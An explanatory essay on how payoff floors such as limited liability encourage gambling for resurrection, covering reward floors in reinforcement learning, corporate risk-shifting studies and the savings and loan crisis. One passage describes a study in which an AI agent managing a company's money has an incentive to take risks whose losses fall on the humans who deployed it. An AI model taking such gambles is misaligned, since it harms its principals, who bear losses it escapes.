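# Limited liability, reward floors and gambling for resurrection

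## Why a floor under losses makes risk attractive

Limited liability is the legal rule that a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If the company cannot pay all its debts, its creditors bear the remaining loss. New York State enacted the first modern law of this kind in 1811, Britain followed in 1855, and most European countries had adopted the principle by the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Supporters argued that it attracts capital, because cautious investors will back a large venture once they know the most it can cost them. Others worried about how those investors would behave, and the English lawyer Edward William Cox complained in 1855 that the rule lets people pursue profits without being responsible for the losses.

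Economists have since turned Cox's complaint into a theory. Someone who keeps all the gains but bears only part of the losses can profit from a bet that loses money on average. The incentive is strongest close to ruin, when only a win can save the chooser and a further loss would leave it no worse off. Economists call taking a bad bet in this position gambling for resurrection. Political scientists use the phrase for leaders who drag out a losing war to stay in office. In *The BLOOS Rule/Gamble for Resurrection*, the economist Hans-Werner Sinn sums up the idea with the proverb "you can't get blood out of a stone" and applies it to the banks of the 2008 financial crisis. Their shareholders expected high profits in good years and knew that they could lose only their capital in a bad one. The same incentive exists wherever a chooser's losses stop counting at some point, as they do for many AI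 systems, because the scores they learn from often have a lowest possible value.

### The floored payoff

Let x be the full gain or loss from some decision, and suppose the chooser's own payoff cannot fall below −f, however bad the outcome. The level −f is the floor. The chooser then receives max(x, −f), the larger of the two numbers. When x lies above the floor, the chooser gets exactly x. When x lies below it, the chooser gets −f and escapes the remaining loss, which is −f − x. So

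max(x, −f) = x + max(−f − x, 0).

Taking the average of both sides, with each outcome weighted by its probability (economists write this average as E), gives

E[max(x, −f)] = E[x] + E[max(−f − x, 0)].

The last term, the shortfall below the floor, is the expected loss beyond the floor, which the chooser does not bear. It equals the floor's value to the chooser. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only when no outcome falls below the floor.

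For example, a bet on a fair coin that pays +10 on heads and −10 on tails is worth nothing on average without a floor. With a floor at −2, the chooser gets +10 or −2, which averages to +4. The formula gives the same answer, because tails comes up half the time and its loss goes 8 beyond the floor, so the shortfall is 4. A floor at −15 adds nothing, because the bet never loses more than 10. Economists say that such a floor does not bind.

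| Coin pays | Floor | Average of the bet | Shortfall | Worth to the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −10 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 or −10 | −2 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| +10 or −16 | −2 | −3 | 7 | +4 |
| +10 or −1,000 | −2 | −495 | 499 | +4 |

The bets in the bottom two rows both lose money on average, one of them ruinously, yet the chooser values them just as highly as the fair coin. Once the tails outcome reaches the floor, making it worse doesn't affect the chooser.

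### Why a wider spread pays

A graph of the chooser's payoff against x is flat up to −f and then rises in a straight line. This upward bend makes the payoff convex. For any convex payoff, the average of the payoffs is at least as large as the payoff from the average outcome, a result known as Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. In the coin example, the average outcome is 0, and a certain 0 pays 0, but the coin pays 4 on average because of the bend.

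Spreading outcomes around the same average therefore helps only when they fall on both sides of the bend. With the floor at −15, both outcomes of the coin flip are on the straight climbing stretch, so the spread adds nothing. A chooser already 30 below the floor also gains nothing from a coin worth 10 either way, because even heads leaves the payoff on the flat stretch. Only a bet that could win more than 30 would help, so a chooser in deep trouble has reason to prefer long shots to modest bets.

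The size of a gamble also matters when the chooser starts above the floor. With the floor at −2, a coin that pays plus or minus 2 is worth nothing to the chooser, plus or minus 10 is worth 4, and plus or minus 20 is worth 9. The value keeps rising with the size of the gamble, without limit. Milne and Whalley (1998), in *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, point out that in the early one-period models of banking, shareholders likewise do best by making the bank's returns as variable as possible, whatever capital it holds. They consider this a weakness of the models, since most banks don't behave this way.

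The floor makes risk attractive even to a chooser with no taste for danger, like the one in the coin example, who cares only about averages. A chooser who dislikes risk will take less of it, but the floor still pushes them toward more. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, study a risk-averse firm that decides how much to put into a risky project. They prove that the firm always takes more risk under limited liability than it would if it had to cover all its losses. They also prove that when the firm's value is below a certain positive level, it bets for resurrection by putting as much as it can into the project.

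### When a floor leads to gambling for resurrection

Most floors have no effect most of the time. If f is the amount the chooser can still lose, the floor adds (10 − f)/2 to the expected value of the plus-or-minus-10 coin. That is 5 for a chooser already at the floor, half a point for one with 9 left to lose, and nothing for anyone with 10 or more. The chooser also needs access to a bet that could lose more than f. A firm with only safe choices cannot gamble, however close to ruin it is.

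There is also the question of what failure costs apart from the bet itself. A chooser that survives usually expects to gain something later, and economists call this expected future gain its continuation value. Write it as V, and suppose that hitting the floor puts an end to it. A chooser with 2 left to lose who declines the coin keeps V. One who takes it gets 4 on average from the bet but keeps V only half the time. Gambling therefore pays if 4 is more than half of V, that is, if V is below 8. With 9 left to lose, V would have to be below 1. In general, when declining leaves the chooser safely where it was, a bet pays if

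E[x] + shortfall > p × V,

where p is the probability that the bet ends in failure. For a bank, V is the stream of future profits that it can collect only by staying open, which Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, call franchise value.

Continuation value can reverse the one-period result even when it has no source outside the firm. *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Berg and Heider, 2024) gives the example of a firm that has 80 in assets and owes 70. A safe project returns the 80, and a risky one adds or subtracts 20 with equal chances. The owner would get 10 from the safe project and an average of 15 from the risky one (either 30 or nothing), and so prefers the risk. Lenders anticipate this and, because bankruptcy also destroys 10 of value, demand a repayment of 90 instead of 70, which reduces the owner's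 expected payoff to 5.

Now suppose the firm starts one period earlier, with 100 in assets and the same debt of 70. If the owner takes the risky project in this first period, half the time the firm ends up with 120 and the owner's stake is worth 50. The other half, it ends up with 80 and the stake is worth only the 5 calculated above. The average is 27.5, less than the 30 the stake is worth if the owner plays safe. The owner therefore avoids risk now to stay out of the range of asset values where lenders would expect gambling in the next period. This may partly explain why the evidence is less clear than the simple theory suggests. In Berg and Heider's survey of empirical studies, about a third found that more debt goes with more risk-taking, a third found the opposite, and a third found that risk first falls and then rises as debt grows.

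However, continuation value discourages risk only while caution can preserve it. Suppose the chooser has 2, owes 10 tomorrow, and will lose everything if it cannot pay. Doing nothing guarantees failure, while the coin offers an even chance of survival, so the chooser should take the coin, and a larger V makes it more attractive. Milne and Whalley find a similar switch in their model of a bank audited at random times. When the bank's capital is below the regulator's minimum, so that the next audit will close it, it picks the riskiest assets available. With the same future profits but capital a little above the minimum, it picks the safest.

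### Who bears the rest of the loss

Someone else bears the losses below the floor, and this transfer is what makes the gamble a problem. In the fair coin with a floor at −2, the chooser gains 4 on average and the other party loses 4. If tails pays −16, the chooser still gains 4 on average, but the other party loses 7, leaving them 3 worse off together.

Some floors don't shift losses to anyone else. A ticket that costs 2 and pays out 12 half the time also leaves its buyer with +10 or −2, for an expected value of +4. But here −2 is the entire loss, with no further 8 falling on a lender or an insurer, and buying the ticket is a good decision. A lowest possible payoff therefore doesn't by itself show that choices are distorted. That depends on whether losses can exceed the floor and who bears the excess.

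Losses below the floor often fall on the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that manages a company's money. If the company goes bankrupt, the agent only stops collecting reward, while the humans who deployed it may still be liable for the company's debts.

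Shifting risk onto others need not hurt them. *Gambling for redemption or ripoff*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, discusses firms that gamble near failure and argues that other claimants may benefit when they would have received little in bankruptcy anyway. Creditors who expect almost nothing from a liquidation have little to lose from a long shot, and they get paid if it succeeds. Whether a gamble near the floor does harm therefore depends on how much the other claimants would have recovered without it.

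### Floors in reinforcement learning

Many of the AI cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving scores. In the standard account, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent picks an action at each step using a rule called its policy, and receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of rewards from a given point onward, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. One run of the task is an episode, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes two ways it can end. Termination means that the task itself has ended, for example through success or a robot's fall, and all later reward is zero. Truncation means that something outside the task, typically a cap on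 the number of steps, stops the episode, and the learning algorithm should still count its estimate of the reward that would have followed.

Such an agent is trained to maximise its average return, so it starts out neutral about risk. Any lean towards gambling or caution has to come from the way the rewards add up, and a floor can enter that sum in several places. It may apply to each step, as in reward clipping, which replaces each step's reward with the nearest value inside a fixed range, or it may apply to the whole return. Suppose one episode has a single loss of 10 and another has ten losses of 1. Without a floor, both score −10. A floor of −5 on the return makes both score −5. A floor of −1 on each step leaves the episode with ten small losses at −10 but raises the one with the single large loss to −1, so the agent learns to prefer one large loss to a run of small ones.

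When losses also end the episode, the agent's return depends on both the floor and the continuation value. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study agents that stop collecting reward once a budget runs out, and they split the agent's expected return into two parts. The first, which they call limited liability, is the floored reward from the next action, and it favours risk. The second, which they call survival, is the expected reward from later steps if the budget lasts, and it favours caution.

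Termination alone can also create a floor, because an agent that receives zero reward from then on avoids any losses it would otherwise have had. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that would have received −1 at every step avoids a loss of 100 when its episode terminates, while one that would have earned +1 at every step gives up a future worth 100. Training code therefore needs to distinguish termination from truncation at a time limit, and for years much of it did not. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains a change to a widely used set of training environments, reports a July 2022 check of the top four search results for a tutorial on a common learning algorithm. Only one handled the difference correctly. The usual mistake is to enter zero at the time limit instead of the estimated value of the future. If that future was good, the agent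 learns too low a continuation value, even though it has not failed.

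## Indebted firms that exchange safe assets for risky ones

Limited liability puts a floor of zero under the payoff to an indebted company's shareholders. If the company has assets A when a debt D falls due, the shareholders receive max(A − D, 0) and the creditors receive the smaller of A and D. Once the company has borrowed, its shareholders may therefore gain at the creditors' expense if it replaces safe assets with risky ones. Economists call this asset substitution, or risk-shifting.

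The standard account comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They compare shareholders to a poker player who has borrowed money at a fixed interest rate and can lose only a very small stake of their own. In their view, this helps explain why nobody lends $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000. Such an owner would have a strong incentive to choose ventures that promised very large payoffs if they succeeded, even if they had little chance of success.

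### A worse project that shareholders prefer

Suppose a firm owes 90 and must choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe one pays 100 for certain. The risky one pays 130 or 50 with equal chances, which averages 90. With the safe project, the creditors get 90 and the shareholders keep 10. With the risky one, the shareholders get 40 or nothing, an average of 20, while the creditors get 90 or 50, an average of 70. So the shareholders gain an average of 10 by choosing a project worth 10 less, and the creditors lose an average of 20.

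The amount of debt decides which project the shareholders prefer. For any debt between 50 and 100, the safe project leaves them 100 − D and the risky one leaves them (130 − D)/2 on average. The risky project is better for them when

(130 − D)/2 > 100 − D, that is, when D > 70.

The average shortfall below the floor gives the same answer. The risky project fails to cover the debt half the time, and the creditors then lose D − 50, so the average shortfall is (D − 50)/2. Choosing the risky project lowers average value by 10, and the average shortfall exceeds 10 once the debt passes 70.

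| Debt | Shareholders, safe | Shareholders, risky | Creditors, safe | Creditors, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| 110 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 80 |

At a debt of 110, the firm cannot repay even with the safe project, so its shareholders gamble for resurrection. They also gamble at a debt of 90, even though the safe project would leave them some money after the firm repaid its debt.

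### Shares as an option on the firm

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price on a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the value of such an option. They and Robert Merton also applied the method to company debt, and Merton's version, from *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973), became known as the Merton model. Merton explained to Mitchell (2004), in *Model Mind*, that a graph of the shareholders' payoff against the firm's assets looks exactly like the graph for a call option. The shareholders can in effect buy the firm back from its creditors by paying off the debt. They will pay if the assets are worth more than the debt and walk away if the assets are worth less.

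A call option's payoff is convex, like that of the coin flip with a floor, so the option gains value when the thing it refers to becomes more volatile. The Merton model puts a figure on this gain for a continuous range of outcomes. Let V be the present value of the assets, σ their volatility (the standard deviation of their yearly return), T the number of years until the debt falls due and r the risk-free interest rate. The shares are then worth

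V × N(d₁) − D × e^(−rT) × N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(V/D) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. N(d) stands for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below d. With assets of 100, a debt of 90 due in a year and an interest rate of zero, a volatility of 20% makes the shares worth 13.6 and the debt 86.4. At a volatility of 40%, the shares are worth 20.6 and the debt 79.4. Doubling the volatility has moved 7 from the creditors to the shareholders, although the firm as a whole is worth no more than before.

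Merton also described the creditors' side to Mitchell. A government guarantee would make a risky bond safe, so a risky bond is worth the same as a safe one minus the value of the guarantee. Anyone who buys a risky bond is both lending money and insuring the firm's assets. This insurance is a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price, and its value is the market price of the shortfall below the floor. In the calculation above, that value rises from 3.6 to 10.6 when volatility doubles.

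The formula holds the value of the assets constant while their volatility changes. Jensen and Meckling acknowledge that it does not strictly apply when the choice of project also changes the firm's total value, as in the two-project example. The option model therefore explains why value moves from creditors to shareholders, but the loss from choosing a worse project needs a separate calculation.

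### What lenders do, and who bears the cost

Lenders who expect shareholders to switch to the risky project will pay less for the firm's debt than they would if it were safe. In the example, with interest at zero, they will pay only 70 for a promise of 90. The owner then has 70 in cash and shares worth 20, for a total of 90, compared with 100 if the owner could credibly commit to the safe project. The difference of 10 is the value that the worse project destroys, which Jensen and Meckling call an agency cost of debt. The owner bears this cost, because lenders who foresee the switch have already allowed for it in the price. The owner would therefore gain from a convincing way to rule out the risky project.

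Charging more interest compensates lenders for the gamble but doesn't prevent it, and can even cause it. Suppose a firm with the same two projects needs to borrow 65, again with interest at zero. A lender who expects the safe project will ask for 65 back, and shareholders who owe 65 prefer the safe project. A lender who expects the risky project will ask for 80, because half the time it will recover only 50. But a debt of 80 is above the threshold of 70, so the higher repayment makes the shareholders prefer to gamble. Both lenders predict correctly and break even.

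Lenders therefore also write restrictions called covenants into their contracts. These commonly limit dividends and further borrowing, or require the firm to keep a certain amount of working capital. Limits on dividends stop shareholders from selling the firm's assets and paying themselves the proceeds before the debt falls due. Jensen and Meckling point out that, to protect lenders completely, covenants would have to cover almost every part of the business, including the riskiness of each project, until the lenders were practically running the firm. Covenants are also expensive to write and enforce, and they sometimes block good decisions. Lenders pass these costs on to the owner, who therefore has reason to find the cheapest form of supervision, for instance by volunteering detailed accounts that would cost the lenders more to compile.

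Collateral gives a lender first claim on particular assets, which makes it harder for the firm to sell them and gamble with the money. Short-term loans also help, because the lender can refuse to renew them if the firm starts taking more risk.

Convertible debt gives lenders a share of the gains by letting them exchange what the firm owes them for shares. Suppose creditors who are owed 90 may instead take 88% of the firm. If the safe project pays 100, they keep the debt, because 88 is less than 90, and the original shareholders get 10. If the risky project pays 130, the creditors convert and the original shareholders get 15.6. That happens only half the time, so the risky project is worth 7.8 to the original shareholders, and they prefer the safe one.

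### Tests on firms in trouble

Economists disagreed from the start about how much this matters in practice. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller wrote in 1972 that such conflicts were probably unimportant, and Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle the question. That evidence is hard to gather because researchers must distinguish the risks managers choose from those outside their control, and the effects of distress from the effects of whatever caused it. An early study by Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan found no unusually risky investments among 31 firms in financial distress.

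*Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) provides better evidence of risk-shifting, using 40 years of data. Firms usually invest less when the future is especially uncertain, because waiting lets them learn more before they commit money. Shareholders of a distressed firm have a reason to do the opposite, since uncertainty raises the value of their option. Eisdorfer found that distressed firms did invest more when volatility was higher, and that their investments created less value at uncertain times. The second result matters because a distressed firm might have had good reasons to invest quickly, but creditors had more cause for complaint if the investments were also worse.

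Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, reached the opposite conclusion from a study of 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. These companies must report their spending on exploratory wells, drilled to find new fields or reservoirs, separately from their spending on development wells, drilled into proven ones. About 26% of the exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of the development wells. In 13% of the yearly company records, exploration added reserves worth ten times what it cost, while in 27% it did not recover its cost. Drilling a well takes at most a few months, so a big discovery could come in time to save a distressed company. Distressed firms should therefore be more likely to gamble here than in most industries.

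Instead, they became more cautious. On average, the companies put 32% of their investment into exploratory drilling and unproven land. This share was lower by about a fifth of that average when a company was in the most indebted quarter of the sample, and by almost a quarter of it in the year before a bankruptcy, although the sample contained only 16 bankruptcies.

Companies that plan to take few risks may feel able to borrow more, so Gilje also looked at two sudden price collapses, in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, futures contracts implied an oil price of about $94 a barrel for December, but the actual price was $41. Gas prices fell less steeply, so companies that had started with similar debts suffered to different degrees, depending on how much oil and how much gas they owned. The average probability of default, which Gilje estimated with the Merton model, rose from 3% to 44% among the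 companies hit hardest and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The hard-hit companies then reduced their risky share, relative to the comparison group, by three-quarters of the average share.

### Why the results differ

This is partly because lenders often step in before a firm can gamble. The companies that cut back most in Gilje's study had short-term debt, bank loans or strict covenants. The covenants set financial targets, and none restricted exploration directly. When a firm misses a target, its lender can demand changes in how the firm is run. The firms had chosen their own loans, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the price collapses, but other studies have similar results.

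Creditors can intervene in time only if they notice the trouble. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2012), in *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, measured a firm's true condition by how many years it was from bankruptcy and its apparent condition by a widely used warning score. Only the firms that concealed their problems shifted risk. The same researchers later found that the link Eisdorfer had reported between volatility and investment came from distressed firms whose trouble was not yet visible.

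*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) tested the idea with hurricanes, which are nearly impossible to predict and which only about half of exposed firms insure against. It treated each company as a collection of businesses and estimated the risk of each business from the share prices of firms that operate only in its industry. After a hurricane, moderately distressed firms raised the volatility of their collection by about 1.2 percentage points, which was larger than over 90% of the changes in the sample. Healthy firms that no hurricane had struck raised theirs by 0.2 points over the same periods. Highly distressed firms lowered theirs by 0.3 points, too little to rule out chance.

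The moderately distressed firms took on this risk mostly by closing safe businesses, often ones with good prospects, and investing in businesses with poor growth opportunities. Among firms hit by hurricanes, the moderately distressed ones were six percentage points more likely to fail over the next ten years than the highly distressed ones, whereas among firms that escaped the hurricanes they were ten points less likely to fail. Aretz and colleagues also found that moderately distressed firms raised their risk if they were complying with their covenants and lowered it if they had broken them. The incentive to gamble may be strongest when a firm is close to ruin, but by then its creditors are often in control.

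Distressed firms may also have reasons of their own for caution. Jensen and Meckling noted that owners who expect to borrow again want to keep a good reputation with lenders, and managers may worry about their careers. Both add to the continuation value that a failed gamble would destroy. Kirti (2018), in *When gambling for resurrection is too risky*, gives a similar explanation for why the American life insurers that suffered most in the 2008 crisis reduced their risk.

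The results also depend on how risk-taking is measured. Eisdorfer measured how much distressed firms invest when markets are volatile, and Gilje measured which wells they drill. Neither measure would capture a gamble on the financial markets. Chen and Duchin (2024), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Take Risk?*, examined companies' financial holdings around the 2014 oil price crisis. Distressed firms with large debts due soon bought substantially more risky assets, including shares, corporate bonds and mortgage-backed securities, and the effect was stronger among firms with few assets to offer as collateral. In Gilje's study, by contrast, short-term debt was associated with safer drilling. The difference may arise because lenders can monitor a company's wells more easily than its securities, which managers can buy and sell within days.

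## Failing banks that gambled and failing banks that did not

A bank's main lenders are its depositors. Other lenders who expect a firm to gamble will charge more interest, write covenants or refuse to renew their loans. Insured depositors have no reason to do so, because the insurer will repay them if the bank fails. The insurer bears the shortfall below the floor instead, and unless it charges riskier banks more, their shareholders can gamble at its expense. In the 1980s, each American deposit insurer charged all its members the same rate. Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance works like a put option on the bank's assets, so it becomes more valuable to shareholders as those assets become riskier. Economists call it moral hazard when protection from losses encourages people to take more risk.

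Insurance also lets a bank keep borrowing after it becomes insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. Few people would lend to an ordinary firm in that position, but an insolvent bank can attract new deposits by offering slightly more interest than its rivals. Banks also start closer to the floor than other firms. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) report in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* that debt funds more than 90% of the average American bank's assets, compared with 52% for the oil and gas companies that Gilje studied.

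### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were American lenders that used people's savings to make home loans, mostly at fixed interest rates. They had their own insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), and regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had traditionally promoted the industry as well as policed it. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more, while their old mortgages earned the same as before. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures ordinary banks, the industry made $0.8 billion in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital, which excludes intangible assets, fell from 5.3% of total assets to 0.5%.

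By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, assuming their debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10%. FSLIC had only $6.3 billion. Many officials also believed the losses were only on paper and would disappear once interest rates fell, and the Reagan administration did not want to spend cash on closures or alarm the public. The government therefore let most of the insolvent thrifts stay open.

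To make this possible, the Bank Board relaxed its standards. It cut the net worth a thrift needed from 5% of insured deposits to 3%, and it let thrifts spread some losses over ten years. When a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one, it could record the amount by which the insolvent thrift's debts exceeded its assets as an asset called goodwill, and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital the industry reported to its regulator.

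Congress made it easier for thrifts to raise money and take risks with it. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, removed ceilings on deposit interest rates and let thrifts lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. The Bank Board also dropped a rule that a shareholder-owned thrift must have at least 400 shareholders. Under the new rules, someone who founded a thrift with $2 million could build it to $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year. The founder could lose the $2 million, and almost any further loss would fall on FSLIC.

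These conditions gave an insolvent thrift a reason to grow as well as to gamble. Suppose it has mortgages worth 90 and owes its depositors 100. It takes in another 100 in deposits and lends all of it to developers, who will repay 115 or 75 with equal probability, for an average loss of 5. If the loans do well, the thrift has 205 and owes 200, so the owners have 5. If they do badly, it has 165 and the insurer must pay 35, whereas closing the thrift at the start would have cost only 10. On average, the owners gain 2.5 and the insurer loses an extra 7.5. Growth matters because a thrift that took in only 50 would still be insolvent even if its loans did well, with 147.5 in assets and 150 in debts.

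Thrifts grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as banks. They attracted deposits by paying above-market interest rates, often through brokers who moved large sums around the country. Mortgages fell from 78% of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986. Some thrifts invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks high-risk lending to property developers was probably the main cause of failures after 1982.

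| Year | Industry assets ($bn) | Net income ($bn) | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets ($bn) | FSLIC reserves ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 604 | 0.8 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 686 | −4.1 | 415 | 220 | 6.3 |
| 1985 | 1,068 | 3.7 | 705 | 358 | 4.6 |
| 1988 | 1,349 | −13.4 | 508 | 297 | −75.0 |

The officials who wanted to wait were partly right, because interest rates fell sharply and many traditional thrifts were profitable again in 1983. But insolvent thrifts still held 35% of the industry's assets, and the Bank Board let them expand along with the rest. From 1984 onward it tried to restrain them, but the industry, the administration and members of Congress fiercely opposed this. Then overbuilt property markets collapsed, especially in the Southwest. The FDIC puts the final cost of the crisis at about $160 billion, more than six times the estimated cost of acting in early 1983.

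Gambling by insolvent thrifts doesn't account for the whole difference. The slump in the Southwest also caused severe losses at commercial banks, and nearly 500 new thrifts opened between 1980 and 1986, so many of the risk-takers were newcomers with no earlier losses to recover. The FDIC's history also doesn't compare insolvent thrifts with similar thrifts that had plenty of capital, so it is hard to tell how much of the risk-taking came from insolvency and how much from the new freedoms that every thrift received.

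### Owners who profit from failure

Some thrift owners may have been looting their companies rather than gambling. In *Looting* (1993), the economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer described owners who pay themselves more than their company is worth and then leave its creditors, or the government, with the debts. This requires lax accounting, weak regulation or light penalties, and the thrift industry had all three.

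Suppose a thrift would be worth 3 to its owner if run honestly. Instead, it lends a developer the full cost of an office block plus enough to cover the fees and the first two years of interest. For two years, the developer pays the thrift with the thrift's own money, so the loan looks healthy and the thrift reports a profit of 5, which the owner takes as a dividend. When the money runs out, the building is half empty and the thrift fails, but the owner is 2 better off than if they had run the thrift honestly.

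A gambler needs the office block to succeed, whereas a looter only needs it to look profitable until the thrift pays the dividend. A looter will therefore make loans with no chance of success, and may prefer careless or dishonest borrowers because they will agree to inflated terms. Once the owner can take out more than the thrift is worth, they will accept any later loss to the thrift in exchange for another dollar now.

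Gambling and looting need different remedies. Limits on volatile investments would restrain a gambler but not someone draining a thrift through apparently safe loans. To stop looting, regulators need honest accounts and control over dividends. It is hard to tell how much of each took place. According to the FDIC's history, more than a few of the new owners committed fraud, but many others "were just greedy".

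### Distressed banks that became more cautious

Much of the evidence for the common belief that failing banks gamble came from the thrifts. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz first tested that belief on commercial banks in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), which they revised and retitled the following year. They used the quarterly reports that every American commercial bank must file, covering about 16,000 banks in the decade around the savings and loan crisis (1985–1994) and about 8,000 in the decade around the 2008 financial crisis (2005–2014).

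A bank counted as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth of the sample on both its equity as a share of its assets and its Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations its earnings would have to fall to wipe out its equity. About 4% of the quarterly records in the first period and 3% in the second qualified. These banks were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years, and the average failure rate was about 2%.

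Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks borrowed less and bought safer assets, the opposite of what they would have done if they typically gambled. Over the following year, their equity ratio rose by about 0.8 percentage points relative to other banks, from a starting average of 4.3% in the first period and 5.7% in the second. The distressed banks were losing about 7% of their equity every quarter, so their ratios would have fallen if they had done nothing.

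The banks achieved this by shrinking and by cutting dividends. In the first period, their total assets fell by 8.3% relative to other banks, their loans by 8.9% and their staff by 7.1%. Their dividends fell by 25.5% in the first period and 30.5% in the second. Unlike the fast-growing thrifts, they also reduced their deposits by about 9% and paid slightly less interest on them. In the 2008 crisis, however, distressed banks that received no government aid raised their equity ratios by only 0.3 points, mainly because they issued little new equity.

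Measures of risk improved too. The average Z-score of distressed banks more than doubled in the first period, and their earnings became less volatile in both periods. In the second period, the banks also moved towards assets that regulators classed as safer. The Z-score result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bank chosen for an unusually turbulent year will often have a calmer one next. The cuts in assets and dividends are more convincing, because they were even larger when the researchers allowed for this kind of rebound by comparing each bank in the second period with its own average over the previous five years.

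Another worry is that the banks that gambled may have failed and dropped out of the data. But the banks that later failed had also been shrinking, and their equity ratios fell because of heavy losses that most did not offset with new equity. The one hint of the thrifts' behaviour is that, in the first period, distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than those that survived.

These results describe the average distressed commercial bank, and some banks may still have gambled. The researchers also observed only the net effect of all the pressures on a bank, so distressed banks might have cut risk even further without deposit insurance. Other studies they review have mixed results. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that American banks tended to choose riskier assets after their share prices slumped, and Baldursson and Portes found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to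 their own owners after the markets turned in August 2007. But in Italy, Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap found that about a third of banks recovered from a large drop in profits, and that these were the ones that had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

### Life insurers in 2008 and banks in 2022

Regulators may have forced the distressed banks to be careful. Kirti separated this explanation from others by studying roughly the 50 largest American life insurers, which own about $2 trillion in bonds. Kirti used changes in parent companies' dividends, equity ratios and share issues to identify the insurers that the 2008 crisis hit hardest. During the crisis, these insurers bought lower-yielding bonds than other insurers did, which indicates less default risk, and reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates.

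Capital rules require insurers to hold more capital against riskier bonds, but they sort bonds into broad categories, so risk varies within each category. The hard-hit insurers moved towards the safer bonds within each category, which the rules gave them no reason to do. Informal pressure from regulators is also an unlikely explanation, because each state supervises insurers separately. These insurers were not cautious by habit either, since in 2005 they had bought more mortgage-backed securities than the others. Kirti found a similar retreat among large banks and concluded that the institutions were protecting their future profits. Other studies have found that financial institutions take more risk after bad news, which Kirti suggests may happen when the shocks are smaller.

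Rising interest rates in 2022 reduced the value of American banks' long-term loans and bonds, much as they had for the thrifts 40 years earlier. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that US banks had used derivatives to hedge only 6% of their assets against interest-rate risk. The banks most vulnerable to losses and runs reduced their hedges, which brought short-term gains but exposed them to further losses if rates kept rising.

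A weak bank that drops its hedges appears to be gambling for resurrection, and four of the five researchers had used that phrase, with a question mark, in the title of an earlier paper. The later paper absorbed the earlier one, but its title and abstract focus on how banks protected the values in their accounts and no longer mention gambling. Banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities as assets they intended to hold to maturity, so that falling market prices would not reduce their reported capital, and the more vulnerable banks were more likely to do this. A weak bank might therefore drop a hedge to gamble on lower interest rates, or to report a gain while it could. Either way, the bank takes more risk without buying anything new, so a study that measures only growth in loans and deposits could miss it.

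### What a failing bank has to lose

The most common explanation for caution is franchise value, meaning a bank's continuation value. In 1990, the economist Michael Keeley used it to explain why American banks had become riskier. For decades, regulation had made banking licences valuable by protecting banks from competition. As competition increased, the licences lost value and banks had less reason to protect them. Keeley found that large banks with a high market value relative to the book value of their assets held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that uninsured depositors thought these banks were safer. But a high market value can also reflect good management, so this pattern alone cannot prove that franchise value made the banks careful.

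Franchise value helps to explain why thrifts and commercial banks behaved differently. Many thrifts earned less on their mortgages than they paid for deposits, and a new owner with $2 million at stake had no long-established business to protect. Thrifts that gambled also gave other institutions less reason to be prudent. The FDIC notes that the gambling thrifts' high deposit rates raised costs for commercial banks and conservatively run thrifts, which would have reduced the franchise value of both.

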